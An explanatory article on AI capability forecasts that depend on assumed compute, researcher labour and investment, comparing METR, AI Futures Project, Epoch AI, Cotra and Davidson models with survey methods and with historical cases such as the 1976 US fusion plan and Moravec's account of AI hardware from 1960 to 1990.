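# AI capability forecasts that depend on assumed labour, compute and capital

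## What does it mean to make an AI forecast conditional on research inputs?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach a stated capability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company, or all of its research. The timing depends partly on the research inputs, which are the number of people working on AI research, the number of chips they have, and the money spent on both. A conditional forecast assumes that these inputs follow a particular path and gives the probability of reaching the capability by a given year if they do. An unconditional forecast gives a single probability or date that averages over all the paths the inputs might take. It is not always clear which kind a published forecast is.

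METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) states the same forecast with and without its conditions. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the forecast is for when AI will do more than 99% of the work of AI research and development (R&D). The title gives only a year. The summary gives a median date of late 2032 "at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress", where compute means the computation that chips supply. A later list of parameters sets compute growth at 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and slower after that.

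Suppose two readers accept this model completely, but one expects investors to keep paying for new data centres into the 2030s and the other expects the money to run out in 2028. Both agree that late 2032 is the right median if compute grows as stated, but only the first will accept "~2032" without that condition. Their disagreement is about finance, so an argument about how AI systems learn would do little to settle it.

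### How money, chips and researchers become capability

Capital pays salaries and buys chips, which an AI company uses in several ways. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a model. Experiment compute goes into trials that search for better algorithms and data. Inference compute runs finished models, some for customers and some as AI workers in the company's own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 10% of its R&D compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

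Researchers use those experiments to improve algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, compared with a base year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was a small model, though, and matching it at predicting text is a narrow test. The paper collects estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, so algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than the number of chips.

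Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, it has twelve times the effective compute. Forecasters like the measure because capability tends to rise with it, whichever factor grew. In most simulations of the *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by a small group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, most of the progress towards general AI comes from software.

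Nobody can calculate effective compute without first choosing a test, because "a given level of capability" must mean a given score on some test. The AI Futures Project conceded this weakness in August 2026, and added that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Capability also feeds back into the inputs. Better models earn revenue, which buys more chips, and they also do research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, traces this second loop from capability to AI research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to capability. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still weaken the link from labour to total research effort.

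Feedback between AI capabilities and research inputs makes it hard to state a forecast's conditions. A forecaster can reasonably treat the number of human researchers as an outside input, and chip purchases too, at least over a few years. But AI research labour depends on how well AI can do research, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict, so a forecaster who assumes a hundredfold rise in it by 2030 has already assumed most of the answer.

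The effect is no longer small. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Anthropic has its own reason to separate the causes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that one threshold in the company's safety policy applies only when progress has doubled and the automation of research plausibly accounts for the doubling. A doubling caused by faster growth in compute would not count.

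### Time horizon as a measure of capability

A forecast needs some measure of capability at the end of this chain. A common choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

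By this measure GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

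The AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time of the time horizon at about four months, but some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether doublings are equal steps, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. That flat stretch may partly explain why a straight line fits the early years.

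By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful. A very long time horizon on software tasks is therefore a different milestone from the automation of research, and two forecasts with identical input assumptions can give different dates because they are about different milestones.

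### Averaging over the input paths

The law of total probability connects conditional forecasts with the unconditional one. Take a milestone M and, to keep the arithmetic short, only two possible input paths: G, on which the inputs keep growing, and S, on which their growth slows. Then

P(M) = P(M | G) × P(G) + P(M | S) × P(S)

where P(M | G) means the probability of M if G happens. The left side is the unconditional forecast. The right side contains two conditional forecasts, each weighted by the chance of its path.

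Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 0.7 probability of arriving by 2032 if inputs keep growing and 0.3 if they slow, and thinks continued growth is 70% likely. The forecaster's overall probability is then (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58. A second forecaster with the same conditional forecasts, who thinks continued growth is only 40% likely, gets (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.46. They disagree about whether the milestone is more likely than not by 2032 only because they disagree about how likely inputs are to keep growing.

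Agreement can mislead in the same way. A third forecaster might say 0.9 with continued growth and 0.1 without it, and put the chance of growth at 60%. The average is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, the same as the first forecaster's. If chip purchases then collapse, the first forecaster's probability falls to 0.3 and the third's to 0.1. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the published averages alone, because the three numbers behind each average can't be worked out from it.

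The importance of stating the condition depends on the gap between the conditional forecasts. In the example the gap is 0.4, so a difference of 30 percentage points in the probability assigned to growth moves the average by 0.12. If the conditional forecasts had been 0.55 and 0.50, the same difference would have moved the average by only 0.015, and stating the condition would have added little. How wide the gap is in real forecasts is an empirical question.

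If the median date is 2031 on one path and 2045 on the other, the forecaster has to find the overall median from the probabilities that the capability arrives by each year. These are averaged across the two paths, weighted by how likely each path is, and the overall median is the year in which the average passes one half. Taking a weighted average of 2031 and 2045 does not generally give the same answer. Real inputs can follow far more than two paths, but the method is the same.

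### Background clauses, input paths and policy choices

A forecast can be "conditional" on quite different kinds of assumptions. The loosest is a background clause, which excludes events that would upset almost any forecast. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (May 2023) has an unusually full one. The paper forecasts that transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that makes the world economy grow by 30% in a year, will probably arrive within 15 years if there is no coordinated delay, substantial regulation, great-power war or similar catastrophe, global depression, or serious error in the author's basic picture of reality (living in a simulation, for example). The unconditional median was about 20 years. The five-year difference is not due to the clause alone, because the longer figure also allows for the chance that the model was wrong.

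A forecast that is conditional only on there being no war or depression assumes very little about compute. Compute could double or grow fivefold every year, and the condition would hold in both cases.

A more demanding condition is an input path, which is a year-by-year schedule of one or more research inputs. In METR's 2032 model, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its annual growth falls gradually from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Anyone can compare this schedule with what companies have bought and whom they have hired. The verbal condition was looser. Growth "at current rates" would multiply compute by nearly 18 over the three years from 2030 to 2032, but the schedule multiplies it by less than 8, so a reader who took the words literally would have had a different forecast in mind from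 the one METR calculated.

The remaining kind of condition is a policy choice by governments or companies about how fast to develop AI. The AI Futures Project admitted in its August update that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. It now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", because it considers this more informative than guessing how much slowdown there will be.

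Readers can miss a forecast's condition when the title leaves it out. According to the title of the November update by Lifland and colleagues, the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. In the text, they forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urge the industry to pause or slow down. If it did, the conditional forecast could still be sound, but the title would probably be wrong.

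Some policy choices can be expressed as an input path, but a policy can also change how chips are used without changing how many there are. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the capabilities share, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company could own the same chips throughout, so a forecast conditional only on total compute would give the same date with or without the cap. To account for the cap, the forecaster would need to specify training and experiment compute separately, or state the policy.

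Conditional forecasts let readers apply their own views about money, chips and regulation, but readers who need a single date have to do more work to get one. Averaging the conditional forecasts gives that date but hides the views behind it. Forecasters could publish the conditional forecasts, the average, or both.

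## What do existing AI forecasts already assume about inputs?

Most published AI forecasts, including many that give a single date, depend on an assumption about research inputs. In a survey, the assumption may be a few words at the start of a question, and in a trend line it may be unstated.

### Expert surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers and other experts in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to do most human jobs. They told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Later surveys kept the phrase, including the one reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, and 2,778 people answered it in the autumn of 2023.

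This background clause is vague. It clearly excludes a world war that closes the laboratories. It is much less clear whether it excludes a collapse in AI funding, because investors could abandon AI companies while science in general carried on undisturbed. Two respondents who both expected such a collapse could therefore answer differently if only one of them read the clause as excluding it.

The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents could therefore ignore whether a lab would want to pay for that work. They still had to guess how many chips and researchers the lab would have by then, but the survey didn't ask for those guesses. It asked about inputs directly only in a separate question, about how much slower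 the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input.

One of the questions was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it included the clause about scientific activity. Another was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and it omitted the clause. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

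The clause may explain some of the 69-year gap, but the survey never varied it by itself, so how much it explains is unknown. Grace and colleagues name it as one possible cause, since respondents might have expected a major disruption to science and allowed for it only when the question didn't rule it out. The questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about when employers would adopt AI.

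A rough calculation suggests the clause is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose respondents gave full automation an 80% chance by 2116 if science continued undisturbed, and no chance if it did not. To get an overall probability of 50%, they would have to think a disruption 37.5% likely, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Someone could believe that, but it is a strong belief about the next ninety years.

Wording changes unrelated to inputs also had large effects on the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. On the question about every task, which had the same clause in both versions, the 50% date was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities.

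All of these dates are now out of date. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives more recent figures. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at forecasting.

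These dates are also conditional, but on the outcome. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, then asked for the year, assuming they would. The median answer to the first question was 80%. Assuming the panel would agree, experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 40% and 60%, although multiplying group medians is only approximate. The unconditional 50% date would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065, noticeably later than the published 2050.

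The institute's account of the question states no assumptions about chips, money or researchers, so each panellist supplied their own. However, the definition of AGI limits the cost of running the system to five times that of the equivalent human labour, so a system that was capable enough but needed too many expensive chips would not count.

### Trend extrapolation

A forecaster can extend a trend without mentioning inputs. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project's August update, forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Its measure is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes the company's engineers.

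The calculation uses only three estimates from Kokotajlo: a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That excess must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This calculation doesn't include compute or staff, but AI companies were adding both throughout the period in which uplift grew, which is part of the reason the doubling time is five months. If companies stopped adding them, the three numbers would not change and the forecast would still be May 2028.

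The AI Futures Project pointed out that simply extending METR's time horizon trend by calendar date leaves out changes in the growth of compute and labour, as well as the effect of AI on AI research. Limits on chip production, investment or recruitment would slow the trend, while automated research would speed it up. These effects could cancel out for a while, so a steady trend does not prove that inputs are still growing as before.

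Revenue is odder to extrapolate because it is also a source of capital. The AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The extrapolation assumes that the companies will get enough chips to serve all those customers.

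In August the team began plotting revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, instead of against the date. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The team's model then estimates when AI will reach a given score, so a slowdown in data centre construction now makes the forecast date later. The team had to state how it expected inputs to change, because a curve of revenue against capability gives no date without an assumption about how fast capability will grow.

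Forecasters sometimes correct for the problem by hand. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario they had helped write in 2025, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would reduce the pace further, leaving aside any help AI gives to research.

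Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growth in compute as the main driver of AI progress. On that view, a forecaster can project capabilities by projecting compute, along with the investment, data and electricity needed to supply it. Because the report states this assumption openly, readers who doubt the investment can tell which part of the forecast to reject.

### Models with explicit input paths

Other forecasts calculate the date from the inputs. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires, projects how much will be available each year, and finds the year in which the supply is large enough. For a single training run,

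effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.25 times as much computation, and algorithms become twice as efficient, then effective compute grows fivefold a year and reaches the milestone in a little over four years. If spending stays flat but the other two trends continue, it takes about seven and a half years.

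Four well-known models build on this idea. They differ mainly in which inputs the forecaster sets and which the model calculates from AI progress.

| Model | Inputs the forecaster sets | Inputs that respond to AI progress | Central date | What the date alone does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | Spending on a training run, price of compute, algorithmic efficiency | None | 2050, for transformative AI | Somebody has to be willing to pay for the training run |
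| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Schedules for spending on chips and research | AI research labour, and through it algorithms and chip designs | 2040, for AGI | Partly automated research brings the date forward |
| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | Patience, attitude to risk, returns to research, cost of expanding quickly | Investment, chips and algorithms | 2034, for AGI | An imaginary planner decides how much the world invests |
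| AI Futures Model, 2025–26 | Compute and human researchers, year by year | AI coding labour and research judgement | November 2027 to January 2030, for the Automated Coder | The input schedules date from December 2025 |

The dates are for different milestones, and an Automated Coder could arrive years before an AI that transforms the economy.

Cotra's 2020 report has the simplest treatment of inputs. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, and considered six hypotheses about how much. Three separate trends then determined when a company could afford that much computation. One was the price of compute, which Cotra expected to halve about every two and a half years. AI progress could not change these trends, so an AI system that designed better chips in 2035 would not have changed the forecast.

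Davidson added that effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which presents a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report's main question is how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. As AI takes over some of these tasks, the feedback loop between capability and research effort begins, through better chips and algorithms.

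Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a blog review, gives the model's answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Spending on chips and research, however, follows growth rates that Davidson chose. Spending can speed up in the model once AI looks valuable enough, but the forecaster decides when and how fast. The 2040 date therefore depends on both a calculated feedback loop and a guess about investors. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

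In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) even the spending is something the model works out. A "social planner" divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital so as to give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner's spending on software research improves algorithms according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is software efficiency and I is the money spent on research. The constant θ sets how productive research is to begin with, λ sets how strongly extra money speeds it up, and a positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A matching equation covers hardware. Since I is an amount of money, the model does not distinguish between hiring researchers and buying compute for their experiments. A shortage of one that the other could not make up for would not appear in it.

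The planner behaves very differently from real investors. In the basic version, it knows in advance that AI will eventually automate every task, and it starts investing long before this produces any return. With the default settings, it immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic. It estimates that investing 10% of world output would be about a 50-fold increase on the level at the time, so 20% would be about a hundredfold increase.

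Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions. Readers can easily miss that advice when the 2034 date appears in a list of forecasts, as it did in one by the AI Futures Project. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which would make the date too early, and an optional version in which the planner is unsure whether automation will stall tends to delay investment. The model also represents all algorithmic progress with one number, which, according to the paper, could put its milestones too early or too late.

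The AI Futures Model assumes fixed schedules for compute and human labour at a single leading AI company, with growth in both slowing over time. AI affects the forecast by doing some of the coding and by improving "research taste", the judgement needed to choose experiments and learn from them. AI does not speed up chip production in the model, so even after it has overtaken every human researcher, the company gets no more chips than the schedule allows. The forecasters adjust for this by hand.

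The team's revisions give some idea of how much the schedules matter. With typical settings, its early 2025 model gave a date for a superhuman coder about five years earlier than its December 2025 model did. About one year of the difference came from assuming slower growth in compute and human labour. About another year came from counting experiment compute as an input to software progress, because the older model had counted only labour. Most of the rest came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

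### The AI Futures Project's latest dates

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. The main reasons were a faster time horizon trend and Kokotajlo's view, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. In August, Kokotajlo's median moved again, to November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three August medians assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

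The forecast moved about two years earlier while the input schedules stayed the same. According to Halstead's notes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team had not updated the schedules since December 2025, although Halstead had come to expect more capital spending by AI companies. Chip purchases may have been exceeding the forecast, but they did not cause the change in the model's dates.

Kokotajlo was also encouraged that the methods based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is some evidence about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which each method estimates, but not about the inputs, because all three rely on the same schedules for compute and human labour.

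The ranges around the medians are very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The 2070 date is so late partly because of the model's schedules for compute and labour. One of the forecasters, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, said that both grow more slowly in the model's later years. If the milestone doesn't arrive while inputs are growing quickly, each further step takes longer, and the remaining probability spreads over decades.

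In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is making progress, which they interpret as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such an acceleration by November 2026 below 4%. Among the simulations that matched it, the median date for replacing human AI researchers was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller acceleration in May.

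The result depends on the acceleration coming from AI rather than extra compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast under one model of AI research, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks something like this is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments.

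Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour has grown as much as the acceleration seems to require. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast, whereas it would have to make them about seven times as fast to explain Anthropic's progress on its own. The 1.3 figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher.

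The two explanations lead to different forecasts. An acceleration caused by AI labour should grow as the AI improves, whereas one caused by a burst of experiment compute lasts only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips at the faster rate. The November forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, but that does not settle which to expect, because a company could intend to go as fast as possible and still run short of compute.

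## Which past forecasts failed because the assumed inputs never arrived?

Forecasters who miss a date often say that the money or the machines never came. This is sometimes true, but it is also a convenient excuse. The explanation holds only if the forecaster named the input or clearly relied on it, the input fell short, and there is some reason to think that researchers would have reached the goal if it had arrived.

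Governments publish their budgets, so it is usually easy to check whether funding fell short of what a forecast assumed. It is hard to tell whether the forecast would have come true with full funding, because nobody can rerun a decade with more money. The available evidence comes from cases where the input did arrive, such as a better-funded branch of the same field or an early stage of the same project. Forecasts that failed even though their inputs arrived are also useful, because they show that a shortage doesn't explain every failure.

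A missed date does not refute a conditional forecast if the input it assumed never arrived.

### The 1976 fusion plan

The clearest case is nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the federal agency that then ran fusion research, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan set out how the United States might get from laboratory experiments to a demonstration reactor that would show electricity companies that fusion was safe, reliable and competitive.

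Its planners thought that physics results, engineering results and government policy would set the pace. Since others would decide the policy, including the funding, the planners did not commit to one date. They drew up five alternative programmes, called Logics.

| Programme | ERDA's description | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of effort | Possibly never | Open-ended |
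| Logic II | Moderate expansion, with new projects waiting for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive, with new projects starting when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated, with a great many problems tackled at once | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The costs cover the period from fiscal year 1978 until the reactor starts up. Logic IV costs less in total than Logic II because it has fewer years of running costs, but it needs far more money each year.

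ERDA's reference case, Logic III, set out a sequence of machines. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981, using magnets to hold hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. A larger machine would follow in about 1985 to test ignition, the point at which the fuel keeps itself burning. After that would come an engineering test reactor, an experimental reactor in the early 1990s that produced more electricity than it used, and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

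This is nearly a conditional forecast with an input path, except that it gives target dates instead of probabilities. ERDA also estimated how much the date could vary under a single budget. With Logic III funding, good results at a 1979 review could bring the reactor forward to 1995, and disappointing ones could delay it to 2005. If the results were poor, the planners would have to reconsider, and ERDA gave no date for that case. Physics and engineering could therefore move the date by ten years under one budget, while the dates for the four programmes that had them differed by up to fifteen years.

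### The money that followed

According to Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), a history for the Congressional Research Service, the Administration preferred a slower and cheaper programme. The congressional committee in charge called the delay unacceptable, told ERDA to aim for the late 1990s again and authorised extra money. In 1980 Congress went further and passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set targets of 1990 for a fusion engineering device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor.

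Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recalls that the US fusion Act called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. President Carter signed it in October 1980, just as the energy crisis was ending, and it was never implemented. The Act authorised the programme, but yearly appropriations never matched the plan.

The next table compares two of ERDA's schedules with the appropriations Rowberg lists, in millions of 1978 dollars. Amounts in 2000 dollars are divided by 2.44, the ratio between Rowberg's two figures for 1978.

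| Fiscal year | Needed for a reactor in 1998 | Needed for a reactor in 2005 | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 403 | 322 |
| 1985 | 686 | 415 | 273 |
| 1990 | 746 | 613 | 173 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 600 | 168 |

Funding was slightly above the Logic II schedule in 1978 and 1979, fell below it in 1980 and never caught up. By 1990 the programme was getting less in real terms than in 1976, when ERDA wrote the plan. From 1978 to 1998 Congress appropriated about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of what Logic III required.

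Without the expected money, the United States built TFTR but, as Dean points out, never built another major machine to follow it. In 1990 a government panel proposed a new plan, with a demonstration reactor in 2025. The plan assumed an ignition machine in the early 1990s and a budget rising from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. The government cancelled the machine, and the 1996 budget was $244 million. Congress then had TFTR shut down and pulled the country out of ITER, the international project to build a much larger tokamak.

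The forecast of a fusion reactor by 2000 clearly depended on more funding than Congress provided. Under ERDA's own plan, the actual funding implied a reactor some time after 2005, and possibly never. People who say that fusion scientists promised a reactor by 2000 and failed to deliver it leave out the funding condition.

### Would the money have been enough?

It is much less certain that the forecast would have come true with the assumed funding. Dean argues that if the ignition machine of the early 1990s had gone ahead, it would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and knew the programme well, but was hardly neutral. *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* appeared under a heading that blamed "a weak-willed government". Even if Dean is right, it would have taken several more machines to get from ignition to a power station.

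Before the worst of the shortfall, Congress's auditors at what was then the General Accounting Office (GAO) warned in *Fusion* (1979) that formidable physics and engineering problems remained and that researchers had probably not identified all of them. Fusion researchers had already been too optimistic in the 1950s, when they expected a demonstration reactor within ten years, and again in their later predictions of breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to create the reaction.

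In 1979 scientists predicted breakeven by the mid-1980s. TFTR, the part of the plan that Congress did pay for, offers a partial check on that prediction. According to Rowberg, the programme repeatedly put off the experiments meant to show that fusion was scientifically feasible. By 2000 the largest tokamaks had produced about 0.6 times the energy used to heat the fuel, and a working reactor would need to produce more than ten times the heating energy. Rowberg expected the remaining engineering, such as refuelling the reactor, removing its waste and turning its heat into electricity, to be as hard as the science had been.

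Scientific progress and funding also affected each other. Rowberg thinks that Congress lost patience in the 1980s partly because it realised that a commercial plant was still decades away. If so, disappointing science caused some of the funding shortfall. It can't have caused all of it, because the Administration chose the slower programme in 1976, before TFTR had produced any results, and the energy crisis ended for reasons unrelated to plasma physics.

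The reactor could not have met ERDA's 1998 date without the machines. Even with them, it might well have been late, since ERDA itself allowed for a seven-year delay under full funding. The funding shortfall is enough to explain why there was no reactor in 1998, but it is weak evidence that $15 billion would have produced one.

### Moravec's account of AI from 1960 to 1990

In *Power and Presence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1960 and still did in 1990. Computers improved enormously over those thirty years, but AI researchers used cheaper and cheaper ones: $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

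Between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, a dollar came to buy about a thousand times as much computation, but the price of the machines used for AI fell by the same factor, so the amount of computation any one program could use did not grow. Moravec (1998) adds, in the caption to *The big freeze*, that the number of machines grew as funding fell, which spread the money more thinly. The field as a whole may still have had far more computation in 1990 than in 1960.

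Moravec had two pieces of evidence that this freeze in computing power held AI back. The first was computer chess, whose prestige attracted big companies and fast machines. In March 1977, a program running on a machine about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers won the Minnesota Open against human players. Over forty years, the number of move sequences chess programs could explore rose ten-million-fold, and their ratings rose from 800, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700, the world champion's level. The second was the progress AI made once the freeze ended. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997, and in those years machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

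If researchers had still been using $10 million machines in the early 1980s, they would have had 100 MIPS, since 1 MIPS then cost about $100,000. On Moravec's account, reading and speech recognition might then have arrived more than ten years sooner, but human-level AI would not have. By the late 1980s the same budget would have bought 1,000 MIPS, which Moravec thought was enough to do the work of a human retina. He estimated that the whole brain needed 100,000 times more.

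It is also unclear how much the failed forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s relied on faster machines. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only the theory was missing. A forecaster with this view has misjudged how much computing power is necessary, rather than expected computing power that never arrived. Others did hope that better computers would soon close the gap. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, added that researchers had stopped discussing the problem, partly because they feared AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

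### Hanson's objections

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer mattered. He argued that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that nobody had more than 1 MIPS, and Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, before 1990.

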